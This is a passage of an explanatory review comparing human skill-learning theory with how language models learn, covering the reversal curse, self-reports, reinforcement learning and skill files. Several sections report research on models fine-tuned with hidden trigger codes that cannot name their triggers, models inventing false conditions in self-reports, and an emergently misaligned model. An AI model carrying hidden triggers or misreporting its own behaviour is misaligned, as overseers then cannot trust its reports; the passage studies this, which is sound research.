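The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. When a next-token model trains on "A is B", it is rewarded for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point about ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. On one of the tasks with invented celebrities, GLM scored about 80% in the reverse order and Llama scored zero. Changing Llama's fine-tuning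 raised its score by about 70 points.

Changing the training data also reduces the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. The models became far better at reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a model with a billion parameters from near zero to 50% on reversed questions by changing its fine-tuning data. They also proved that even a transformer with one layer can overcome the curse, so the curse isn't a fixed limit of next-token models.

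*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence that a repaired model stores one fact and reads it in either direction, as people seem to. In models trained by methods that involve filling in hidden words, the internal representations looked like two separate entries, one for each direction. A model answered reversed questions only if training had made it predict the missing name, which gave it practice in the other direction.

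*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on learning from scattered evidence, found an exception. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions such as x + 14. Although the model had only predicted outputs from inputs in training, it could also work out the input from the output. They suggest that it used what it already knew about undoing a calculation. That knowledge doesn't help with recalling a person's name from a film title, because the name can't be calculated from the title.

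### Two kinds of one-way knowledge

The fourth prediction was that a skill practised in one direction would transfer poorly to the other. This holds for models. People show an asymmetry too, but it probably has a different cause.

In the sports experiment by Anderson and colleagues, a small difference between the two directions appeared, but only after long practice. When a one-way production didn't apply, people could still use the rule they had put into words, which worked in both directions.

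GPT-3 never had a fact it could use in both directions. The asymmetry was nearly total as soon as the model had learned the sentence. It results from the direction of the predictions in training, so it requires neither a production nor long practice. If an experimenter gave people and the model more practice in one direction, the theory predicts that the gap would widen in people, but a model that already scores zero in reverse could not score any lower.

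Memorised sequences may be a better human parallel. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and many experiments have found that lists are harder to recall in reverse. Berglund and colleagues mention these findings, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models.

For Pangolin, the fourth prediction was about naming the chatbot from its behaviour. An experiment with an invented persona called Quanta-Lingua comes close to testing this. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to steer users towards saying one word when playing Quanta-Lingua and a different word when playing its usual self. When asked an open-ended question about which AI systems liked to talk about rings, the model never named Quanta-Lingua. It did better when the question offered the name as an option. Asked whether it or Quanta-Lingua was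 more likely to steer a conversation towards a particular word, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.82. In a harder version, the alternative to Quanta-Lingua was an invented name that hinted at the word, such as "RingBot". The model still gave Quanta-Lingua a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.01 for GPT-4o without this training.

### From doing to saying

In Fitts's and Anderson's accounts of skill, learners stop rehearsing a rule as they get better at it, and may end up with a fluent skill that they struggle to describe. Anderson, for example, could dial telephone numbers that he could not recite.

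Practice doesn't always make people lose the ability to recall a rule. Suzuki and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fluent knowledge. People who learn a grammar rule in words and practise it for a long time can usually still recall the rule, while people who pick up a pattern from extensive reading may use it correctly without ever being aware of it. So the theory gives a firm prediction only for the second group, and a model trained purely on demonstrations is more like that group than the first.

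Even people who notice a rule tend to describe it loosely. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which participants' stated rules were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying. But in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, people who stated the rules better also played more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.54 among models.

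### Behaviours that models can name

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money and other prizes, such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $100. In one version, the right answer was always the risky option, but the training data did not include words such as "risk".

They then asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. It chose "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A copy trained on the safe options always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without this training mostly gave milder answers, such as "balanced". The trained models could also use the information indirectly. The risk-seeking model tended to reply in German to a question about photosynthesis after they told it that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French.

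In the second, harder experiment, the model learned to play a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "bark", without using the word itself. The training conversations stopped before the word appeared. Afterwards, the model could pick the word out of a list of 100 with over 90% accuracy. It was less reliable when asked about the purpose of the game, but still much more reliable than an untrained model.

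These models could describe behaviour they had learned only from examples, without any practice at describing it, which is the reverse of what the human theory would suggest. GPT-4o could name a tendency that nobody had described to it, while GPT-3 had struggled to perform tasks from a description. The models differ too much to compare directly, but the results rule out any general claim that models can't connect behaviour with description.

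Treutlein and colleagues found something similar with facts about the world. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances to five cities identified only by code names, a task like the one Wang and colleagues used, and it named the right city 56% of the time. In an experiment with functions, it could often write a function's correct definition in code after training only on pairs of numbers. It had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

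GPT-3.5 did worse when the training examples were in its prompt and it had to answer without reasoning in writing than when it was trained on them. Descriptions show the opposite pattern, since models follow them better from the prompt than from their weights. Adjusting the weights over thousands of examples seems to be a good way to find a pattern in them, though GPT-3.5 could read at most 200 examples at once and later models may do better.

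In an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers checked whether models that calculated a function well also defined it well. Treutlein and colleagues had expected some connection, but the correlation was only about 0.16. If models used a single stored definition for both tasks, they should have succeeded or failed at both more often. Arithmetic mistakes could have hidden the connection, because a model may have learned that a function adds 14 and still add it wrongly.

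### Rules that models can't state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, got much weaker results. In their ArticulateRules tests, a model labels short lists of words as true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the list contains the word "lizard", and then has to explain the rule. Sherburn and colleagues also altered the lists, for example by replacing "cat" with "gato", to check whether the model was using a different rule.

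"Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?" tested whether GPT-3-175B could explain the rules it had learned to apply to lists of words. After fine-tuning, the model labelled more than 90% of the lists correctly, including altered ones, for ten kinds of rule, but it gave no correct explanation in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds, and above 15% on only one. When it chose between two explanations, it beat chance for five kinds of rule before the extra training and nine after it.

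The labelled examples were in the prompt throughout, so GPT-3 didn't have to remember them. It may have learned to write only "true" and "false", which would explain the first score of zero but not why training on explanations helped so little. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 explained its three best rules correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. The age of the model therefore probably explains part of the difference between ArticulateRules and the experiments on risk.

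The type of behaviour may also matter. "Risky" is a common word for a tendency the model already represented, and Wang and colleagues' steering vectors suggest that training simply pushes a model towards such a concept. The model is unlikely to have an existing concept for an arbitrary condition such as "contains the word 'lizard' and a digit".

Models have particular trouble reporting the conditions that trigger their behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to pursue different secret words depending on a code in the user's message. The model assigned a probability of 0.95 to the statement that its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message, but copies trained with scrambled codes, which predicted nothing, assigned it 0.75. When asked which code went with the word "bark", the models couldn't say. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse,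 since training had always run from the code to the behaviour.

Even with extra training, models can still misreport when a learned behavior applies. The method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gets models to describe what fine-tuning has taught them. They may correctly report that they switch to French, but they don't report the marker that makes them switch, and they often invent a different condition. A report without the right condition would miss half of a rule such as "answer in German only as Pangolin".

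### When practice makes a rule harder to report

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a result that looks like what the human analogy predicts. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from corrected recipes and another from a reward for leaving the ingredients out. The share of dishes for which the model listed none of the five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%.

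Agarwal then asked the model which ingredients a traditional chef would use that the model itself would avoid. It named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after training on recipes, and 0.07 after training on rewards. Adding 20 examples of correct answers to the recipe training didn't help.

The model seems to have lost the ability to list the rules for a different reason than a fluent person might. To answer the question, it had to write "garlic" and "butter", and training had made it less likely to write those words anywhere. It also became worse at saying what a professional chef would put in a dish. It included at least one banned ingredient for 93% of the dishes before training, and for 36% or 14% afterwards, depending on the method. The model seems to have learned to avoid some words more than to follow a rule about its own cooking.

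Agarwal notes that the model's own list of ingredients predicted what it would put in a recipe with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each one. This shows some consistency, but it is weak evidence that the model could describe its own behaviour, because listing ingredients is nearly the same task as writing a recipe.

### Whether a report is about the model

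An accurate self-report can also come from general knowledge. For example, a model that calls itself helpful may be right because most AI assistants are. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on twelve model set-ups and nine kinds of behaviour, including how readily a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. They measured how often each behaviour occurred in different situations and asked the model to predict the pattern.

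When a model saw only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what it did. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But models' answers to the same question about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour better, at 0.35. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting the behaviour of AI assistants but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

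These findings are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, who trained a model strongly toward one kind of behavior and found that its self-description changed to match. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-4.1. The model rated itself as more harmful after fine-tuning made it broadly harmful, and as less harmful after further training reversed the change. Blandfort and Pawar asked about finer differences between situations, which no single word such as "risky" could capture.

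The change in how a model describes itself may not be specific to the model. Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking GPT-4o also described a user's friend, Lucy, as fond of risk. Training had apparently made "risky" a more likely answer about anyone. The effect on descriptions of other people mostly disappeared when they added training examples of other people choosing normally, even for people who weren't in those examples.

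*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a stricter test that checks whether the same internal computation produces both the decision and the report. People's reports might not always pass this test. Practising a behaviour can clearly change how a model describes it, but the change may happen through a shared association, without the model inspecting the behaviour.

Practice at describing one's own behaviour has limits too. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their behaviour in earlier tests. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so part of what they had learned to describe was how they behaved before the training.

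## Feedback on words and feedback on actions

In Anderson's theory, a learner who discovers an error can narrow the condition of the production that caused it. The error also lowers that production's strength, which makes a competing production more likely to fire next time.

Both changes depend on knowing which production was at fault. That is easy when the mistake is one verb ending. But when a geometry student gets stuck after ten steps, any of them could be wrong, and being stuck doesn't show which. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A teacher can mostly solve it by saying "you never showed that those two sides are equal."

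Fu and Anderson explain in *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R* that ACT-R at first learned only from whether a reward arrived. They replaced this with a modified form of temporal-difference learning, a computer science method that passes credit from a reward back to the steps before it. Their paper *From recurrent choice to skill learning* uses reinforcement learning to explain how people acquire skills, including the effects of large, uncertain and delayed rewards. The theory of human skill and the training of language models therefore share some ideas about feedback, so the comparison is more promising here than it was for storage.

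### The error on a description

For the last word of the Pangolin sentence, the loss in next-token training is

loss = −log p("German" | "The Pangolin chatbot answers in")

where p is the probability the model gave to "German". The loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and only 0.01 when p is 0.99. The push that training gives to the model's score for "German" is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks by a factor of about 100 too. Once the model knows the wording, further copies of the sentence hardly change it.

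This loss doesn't depend on how the model would answer a question about the weather. Two models can have the same loss on the sentence even if one would reply as Pangolin in English and the other in German. Training on the sentence may still make German replies more likely, as it sometimes did for Berglund and colleagues, but only as a side effect.

The same loss works well on demonstrations. If the training text is a German reply by Pangolin, the loss scores the German words themselves.

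### How a reward reaches the reasons and the action

Suppose that the answer a model writes in reinforcement learning consists of reasons followed by an action. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of the reasons multiplied by the probability of the action given those reasons, so its logarithm is a sum. In the simplest method, called a policy gradient, the update is

change in weights ∝ (r − b) × ∇[log p(reasons | context) + log p(action | context, reasons)]

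Here r is the reward, b is the reward the model usually gets, and ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more probable. Training makes both the reasons and the action more probable when the reward is higher than usual, and less probable when it is lower.

The formula doesn't measure whether the action follows from the reasons. If a model correctly reasons that it should press a blue button, but presses the red one and is rewarded by luck, training reinforces both the reasoning and the press that contradicts it. Luck averages out over many attempts, but reinforcement learning teaches a model to act on its reasons only to the extent that acting on good reasons earns more reward than ignoring them. The reward is also a single number, which can't show which sentence of the reasoning was wrong, so in this simple version every token gets the same credit or blame.

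### Knowing which button to press

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap with a multi-armed bandit task. The model plays a game in an imaginary room with coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward that varies around an average the model doesn't know, and the prompt lists the earlier presses and their rewards. The model has 50 presses, so it has to balance using the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

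A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives every button a value and presses the one with the highest. In a common form,

value = average payoff so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them were on this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is unlimited for an untried button, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

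Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games, making 3,200 decisions in total. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button that really had the highest value. They called pressing that button optimal, and pressing the button with the highest value among those already tried greedy.

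| | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Schmied and colleagues give the share of greedy presses after correct reasoning as both 58% and 64% because they use two denominators. In the table, the denominator is all decisions, which gives 58%. Dividing by only the decisions with correct reasoning gives 64% (58.1 / 90.3). After correct reasoning, the model made the optimal press only 24% of the time. Schmied and colleagues put the share of correct reasoning at 87%, although the table's top row adds up to 90.3%.

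Under these definitions, a press can be greedy without being optimal only while some button remains untried, because once a player has tried them all, the best tried button is the best overall. So in the typical failure, Gemma worked out that an untried button had the highest value but pressed one it had already tried. Identifying an untried button takes little calculation, so the 87% may overstate how well Gemma could run the algorithm.

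Lack of practice at a movement can't explain this, because Gemma presses a button by writing the name of a colour, and it had usually just identified the right one. In Anderson's theory, a beginner with the instruction and the values in working memory would be slow but would press the right button.

### What the reward changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on the payoffs from the game. They credited each answer with the payoffs from that button press and all later ones, so trying a new button could earn credit for later gains. After 30,000 updates, both models' payoffs were closer than before to those of a player who always presses the best button.

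They also explored slightly more. The 2-billion-parameter model tried about 40% of the ten buttons before training and about 50% afterwards. The share fell before it rose, perhaps because choosing a familiar good button brings an immediate reward, while the benefits of exploring come later. When the researchers added a bonus for trying each new button, the share reached 70%. Training also reduced the small model's tendency to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the prompt, but the tendency stayed strong when the prompt contained many repetitions.

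Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but their evidence is mostly indirect. They measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the smaller ones, and showed that those played better afterward.

Written reasons mattered for this kind of training. Without them, the trained 2-billion-parameter model only just matched the untrained model that wrote reasons. Demonstrations worked better than rewards. After fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm, the model played about as well as the algorithm, whether or not the examples included written reasons. Demonstrations show the model the right press every time, instead of only grading the presses it happens to make, as rewards do.

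### A reward for speaking German

A description can help with exactly this problem, as Berglund and colleagues found when they combined one with a reward. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on paraphrased descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, with demonstrations for two of the others. Control models had the same training without the descriptions of Pangolin. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on prompts that asked, in English, how Pangolin would review a film in one sentence:

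reward = positivity of the review (from 0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The control models learned to write more positive reviews but never discovered the bonus for German, and their reward levelled off at 0.94. After 500 updates, the models that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and their reward reached 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs per group.

The descriptions probably mattered because training can reward only what a model writes. If the chance of a German reply is 1%, the first one takes 100 attempts on average, and if the chance is one in a million, it takes a million. In the earlier chatbot test, which used a different prompt, LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time. An occasional German reply was enough in this experiment because its reward was more than ten times the reward for a perfect English review.

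This partly matches the human theory, in which instructions get a learner to a slow, correct performance and practice with feedback then improves it. For LLaMA-7B, however, the description only made the right behaviour common enough for the reward to reinforce.

### German from the wrong chatbots

After this training, the models sometimes replied in German when playing other chatbots too, regardless of how those chatbots were described. Berglund and colleagues describe this as a general tendency in their main text, but the effect in their appendix is weaker, with German at least ten times rarer for the other chatbots than for Pangolin. Barracuda, which the training data described as speaking French and showed doing so, still replied in French about 6% of the time, as it had before.

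An overgeneral production would behave similarly. Every training prompt named Pangolin, so "reply in German" and "reply in German as Pangolin" earned the same reward. Discrimination needs a case in which the production fails, so a child who has heard only singular subjects has the same problem with adding "s" to verbs. Almost any theory of learning would therefore predict some spread to other chatbots. It is more surprising that the models kept German mostly to Pangolin without a single correction. Production compilation could explain this in a person, because a production built from a remembered fact about Pangolin would have Pangolin in its condition.

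In Anderson's 1982 account, as summarised by CogSci Summaries, a website with notes on research papers, using a specific production also strengthens the more general productions that cover the same case. Practice as Pangolin should then strengthen a general habit of following a chatbot's description. In this experiment, Narwhal was described as speaking Spanish, but no training example showed it doing so. As predicted, its share of Spanish replies rose while the models practised as Pangolin, but only from 0.01% to 0.15%, which is far too small an increase to count as much support.

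Later changing Pangolin's language in the descriptions would have been a better test of whether the models had formed something like a compiled routine, but Berglund and colleagues did not do this.

### One explained error

A person can be corrected in words, but the models received only numbers, so comparing how quickly they learn is unfair to the models. Someone who answers as Pangolin in English and hears "no, Pangolin speaks German" will probably get it right the next time, whereas the models needed 500 updates in one experiment and 30,000 in the other. But a person who got only a score for each film review might never think of writing one in German.

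Models can also use an explanation immediately if it is in the context. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 89% of the problems in a set of realistic faulty answers when it saw a user's feedback, and 70% when it didn't. A small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a robot that missed both of its grasps after its task changed. One sentence of correction from a person restored its success, but the robot's control model retained nothing, so each new task needed a new sentence. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) draws a general distinction between feedback in the context, which affects one episode unless the system saves it in an external memory, and feedback used in training, which affects everything the model does later.

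Even within one episode, feedback can fail or do harm. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist taking in corrections, for reasons its experiments could not identify. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six very small models that had sent a faulty command to another program. The probability that they chose the faulty command from four options rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after they read the command and its error message. Most of the increase came from having the command's exact wording in the context. Replacing that wording with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase, but telling the models not to repeat the command didn't reduce it.

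The important question for the comparison with people is whether a model can keep what an explanation taught it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt a problem, read a larger model's critique and try again. Rewarding both attempts usually did little to improve the first. On puzzles about who is lying, first-attempt accuracy reached 35% with this method and 37% after training without critiques. On another puzzle, however, it rose from 13% to 95%.

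They then trained the model to give its corrected answer directly after the original question, with the critique removed. First-attempt accuracy on the lying puzzles rose to 80%. The gain on competition mathematics was much smaller, from 53% to 55% on one test. Replacing the critiques with a bare "correct" or "incorrect" generally gave worse results, so the explanations added useful information beyond whether an answer was right.

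In another version, Song and colleagues trained the model to predict the critique as well as to solve the problem, and accuracy on the lying puzzles reached 88%. Training on words can therefore improve actions considerably. But the critiques described the model's own mistakes, and the model also received rewards for its attempts, whereas training on a description of Pangolin provides neither kind of feedback.

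### Assigning credit with an explanation

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used explanations to work out which part of an answer was wrong. The model first writes an answer. It then processes the same answer again with the feedback in its context, and training compares the two sets of probabilities:

credit for a token = log [p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | question, earlier tokens)]

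A token gets blame if it becomes less likely given the feedback, and credit if it becomes more likely. In one example, the model wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The part of the code that set the end of the list got the blame, and most of the rest got none. This is close to what a teacher's remark does for the geometry student.

On programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with an ordinary reward, and it matched the ordinary reward's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Spreading the credit evenly over each answer reduced the benefit but didn't remove it, so both the content of the feedback and the precision of the credit helped. Smaller models gained less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than with ordinary rewards, presumably because it was bad at using the feedback.

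Comparing probabilities token by token still leaves part of the credit assignment problem unsolved. An early choice, such as a bad first line in a proof, can look harmless but cause errors many steps later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) introduces a method that attributes later errors to such choices, and it outperformed the method of Hübotter and colleagues on science, coding and mathematics problems.

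These results narrow but do not remove the difference between people and models. A fourfold saving is large, but Hübotter and colleagues still used about 80 updates, each based on a batch of attempts. Their closest approach to learning from individual errors was to train a model on one very hard problem at a time, updating its weights after each attempt. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated guessing needed, but that could still mean hundreds of attempts or more.

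The human theory suggests that people might do better because someone who still works from a remembered rule can change it after one correction and use the new version a week later. Changing a compiled production takes longer, so people also need repeated feedback once a mistake has become a habit. The models in these experiments could use a correction immediately if it was in the context, or retain it after many weight updates had taught it to them, but they had no way to do both.

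That conclusion is tentative because none of these experiments tested people on the same tasks. Tayal and colleagues also note that researchers still can't say in general when verbal feedback reduces the number of attempts a model needs. A direct test would give people and models one correction with an explanation, update the models once, and then test both groups on new cases without the explanation.

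## Rules held in the prompt and rules held in the weights

Rules, like corrections, work differently in the context than in the weights. A model usually follows a rule in its prompt, but it may not follow one that appeared only in training.

A rule in the prompt is the closest thing a model has to Anderson's interpretive stage, in which a learner uses general procedures to interpret an instruction and carry it out. Training on ordinary text gives a model something like those procedures, because earlier words often determine what comes next. Anderson's learner has to remember the instruction, but when a rule is in the context, every layer of the model can draw on its wording while the model computes a reply.

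A transformer can't search its weights for sentences relevant to the question as it can search its prompt. The model can compensate by writing the rule out first, which is probably why chain of thought helped the larger models in Dai and colleagues' work combine facts they had memorized. Without that step, models don't reliably act on descriptions they were trained on.

### The same documents in two places

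A fair test has to give the model the same information in the prompt as in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put a set of documents in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on the same set. They scored the model by the probability it gave to each possible answer, so it couldn't write out any steps in either case.

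The first test used the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiments. With all the documents in its prompt, the model matched descriptions to names almost perfectly in the direction it hadn't seen. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four names, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce.

The advantage of prompting was smaller in other tests. One gave the model made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked about them in reverse. The nonsense words may have added to the difficulty, because the model also did much worse on the celebrities when Lampinen and colleagues gave them nonsense names. Another test used syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp). Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, perhaps because word association is enough to solve some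 syllogisms, but prompting still did much better.

The largest test disguised real knowledge about 110 kinds of animals and objects by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. In this test, the fine-tuned model could answer some reversed questions. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another way to conclude that eagles are birds. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, including them in the prompt hardly helped.

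Models can also lack the ability to read from the prompt. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on this test's syllogism questions with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Even the larger version did worse as the prompt got longer, so Lampinen and colleagues gave it only an eighth of the documents at a time in the biggest tests. Anderson's beginners have a similar problem, because instructions take up working memory.

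These tests concern facts. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure that resembles taking a derivative in calculus. Among its rules are

b<sup>x</sup> → x<sup>b</sup>

sin → meep

u × v → v × u + du × dv

where du and dv are the transformed versions of u and v. The expression 35<sup>x</sup> × sin(x) therefore becomes sin(x) × 35<sup>x</sup> + x<sup>35</sup> × meep(x). The model never saw the rules, only worked examples. With few examples, it did better when they were in the prompt. Adding more made little difference there, but steadily improved the fine-tuned model. In this experiment, then, additional practice paid off mainly in the weights.

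Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to move some of the prompt's benefits into the weights. They had a model read the documents in its context and write down what followed from them, including the reversed statements. They then added these inferences to the training data. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one, and sometimes better. A student could do something similar by working out the consequences of a rule and memorizing them. But the researchers had to add this step deliberately, while in Anderson's theory the learner gets the benefit just by using the rule.

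### The hundredth use of a rule

In ACT-R, a person who follows an instruction a hundred times necessarily practises it, but a deployed model's weights stay the same however often it follows a rule in its prompt. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable skills for AI agents, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times but approaches the next one as if it were new.

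Earlier uses of a rule can still help within a single conversation, because they stay in the context as examples, but this benefit ends with the conversation. A developer can also save records of a model's work and train on them later, though this doesn't happen automatically. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) adds that language models have no clear counterpart to the replay of memories, which on some accounts gradually turns single episodes into more general knowledge in human brains.

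A prompted rule matches the interpretive stage but not what comes after it. A model can follow the rule immediately, as a beginner can, but it still has to read the rule each time, even after following it a hundred times.

### Skill files as procedural memory

Developers have tried to fill this gap with written skills, which are folders containing instructions for a kind of task and sometimes scripts to run. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands) first sees only a skill's name and a short description. It opens the instructions if they seem relevant.

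Jiang and colleagues call such skills the agent's procedural memory and cite ACT-R in support. They define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent can call it. The first two resemble the two halves of a production. Unlike a production, however, which fires without being read, a page of instructions has no effect until a model interprets it. Under the definitions used so far, the page is declarative knowledge about a procedure, and an agent returns to the interpretive stage each time it opens the page.

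The label "procedural memory" fits better when the skill is a piece of code, which Jiang and colleagues' definition also allows, because a computer can run code without a model reworking each step. Leung and colleagues use the term even more broadly, for any knowledge of how to accomplish tasks, including diagrams of goals that a model reads in its prompt. Skill files qualify under that definition, but calling them procedural memory in this sense is no reason to expect that using them will make an agent faster or more fluent.

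Skill files can be very useful, whatever they are called. Jiang and colleagues report that curated skills raised pass rates on SkillsBench, a collection of agent tasks, by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered pass rates by 1.3 points, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to wrong or overly specific advice.

Careful checking may make such files more useful. *Learning by Doing*, by Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) at Zep AI, describes a service the company sells that writes skills from records of attempts with verified outcomes. A strong model attempted tasks first, and the resulting skills raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points. However, the weaker models attempted the same tasks, and most of the gain came on those the strong model had solved, so the files may have passed on solutions to particular tasks. In a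 separate test on simulated household tasks, skills written from a small model's own runs helped it about as much as, or more than, repeated fine-tuning had in earlier research.

### When a model can't use the instructions

*From Execution to Capability* (2026) shows that good instructions may not help a weaker model. Its researchers wrote general procedures for scientific programming by comparing successful and failed attempts, then put these procedures in the prompts of two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The test had 80 problems divided into 338 smaller steps. With the procedures, the 27-billion-parameter model gained 3.85 percentage points on the steps and 6.26 on whole problems, or about five more problems solved. The 9-billion-parameter model solved seven problems both with and without the procedures.

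Following an instruction takes general skills that the instruction doesn't supply. A model has to recognize that a procedure applies, fit it to the formulas and data at hand, and keep to it over many steps. Anderson's geometry students had trouble when their textbook assumed one such skill, checking whether a rule implied a statement.

The researchers then had the larger model solve about 2,000 training problems with the procedures in its prompt, and trained the smaller model on the finished code without showing it the procedures. The smaller model had solved seven of the 80 test problems before this training and solved 16 after it. A copy trained on code that the larger model had written without the procedures solved 11. But the researchers had used 50 of the 80 problems while developing the method, and on the other 30, the two trained copies differed by only one problem.

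If that small advantage is real, written procedures can improve the skill of a model that can't follow them. Anderson's learner starts from the written rule and produces the first slow performances, but here the larger model did all the interpreting and the smaller one learned from the results.

### Compiling a skill outside the model

In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) built something closer to knowledge compilation, though they took the idea from software that speeds up programs, not from psychology. They found that agents typically needed about 14 model calls to complete a request using a skill, and that many of those calls were for mechanical work, such as copying a value from one command into the next.

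In the first setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to turn a skill file into programs before it had ever done the task. This usually used more tokens than it saved. Counting the compilation, the model used 1.24 times as many tokens per task as when it simply followed the skill. It had to guess details that only appear during the task, and it often guessed wrong. On 32 of 84 tasks a program failed visibly, and on ten others a program returned a wrong answer without any error message.

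Ni and colleagues then let the agent complete each task once and compiled the record of its actions. Their system, SkillCache, merges neighbouring mechanical steps into a single program and leaves steps that need judgment to the model. When the same request came again, Sonnet 4.6 used 81% fewer tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 used 74% fewer, with almost no change in performance.

This resembles production compilation in several ways. The system had to carry out the instructions, not just read them, to produce a reliable routine. If a program fails, the model takes over that step and can go back to the original skill, much as a person can fall back on general productions. The routines can also become too specific. Three of the Sonnet routines had a value from the first request built into them and gave wrong answers when Ni and colleagues changed that value. The air traffic player whose eyes still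 go to the old position of Hold Level 1 makes the same kind of mistake.

However, SkillCache keeps its routines in files and doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting a file removes the routine. It forms a routine after one run, whereas Anderson thought it important that people compile gradually. The routines also work for other models, and those compiled from Opus raised the average scores of three openly available models by 16 to 25 percentage points. People can't copy or delete a practised skill in this way.

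### Training away the written steps

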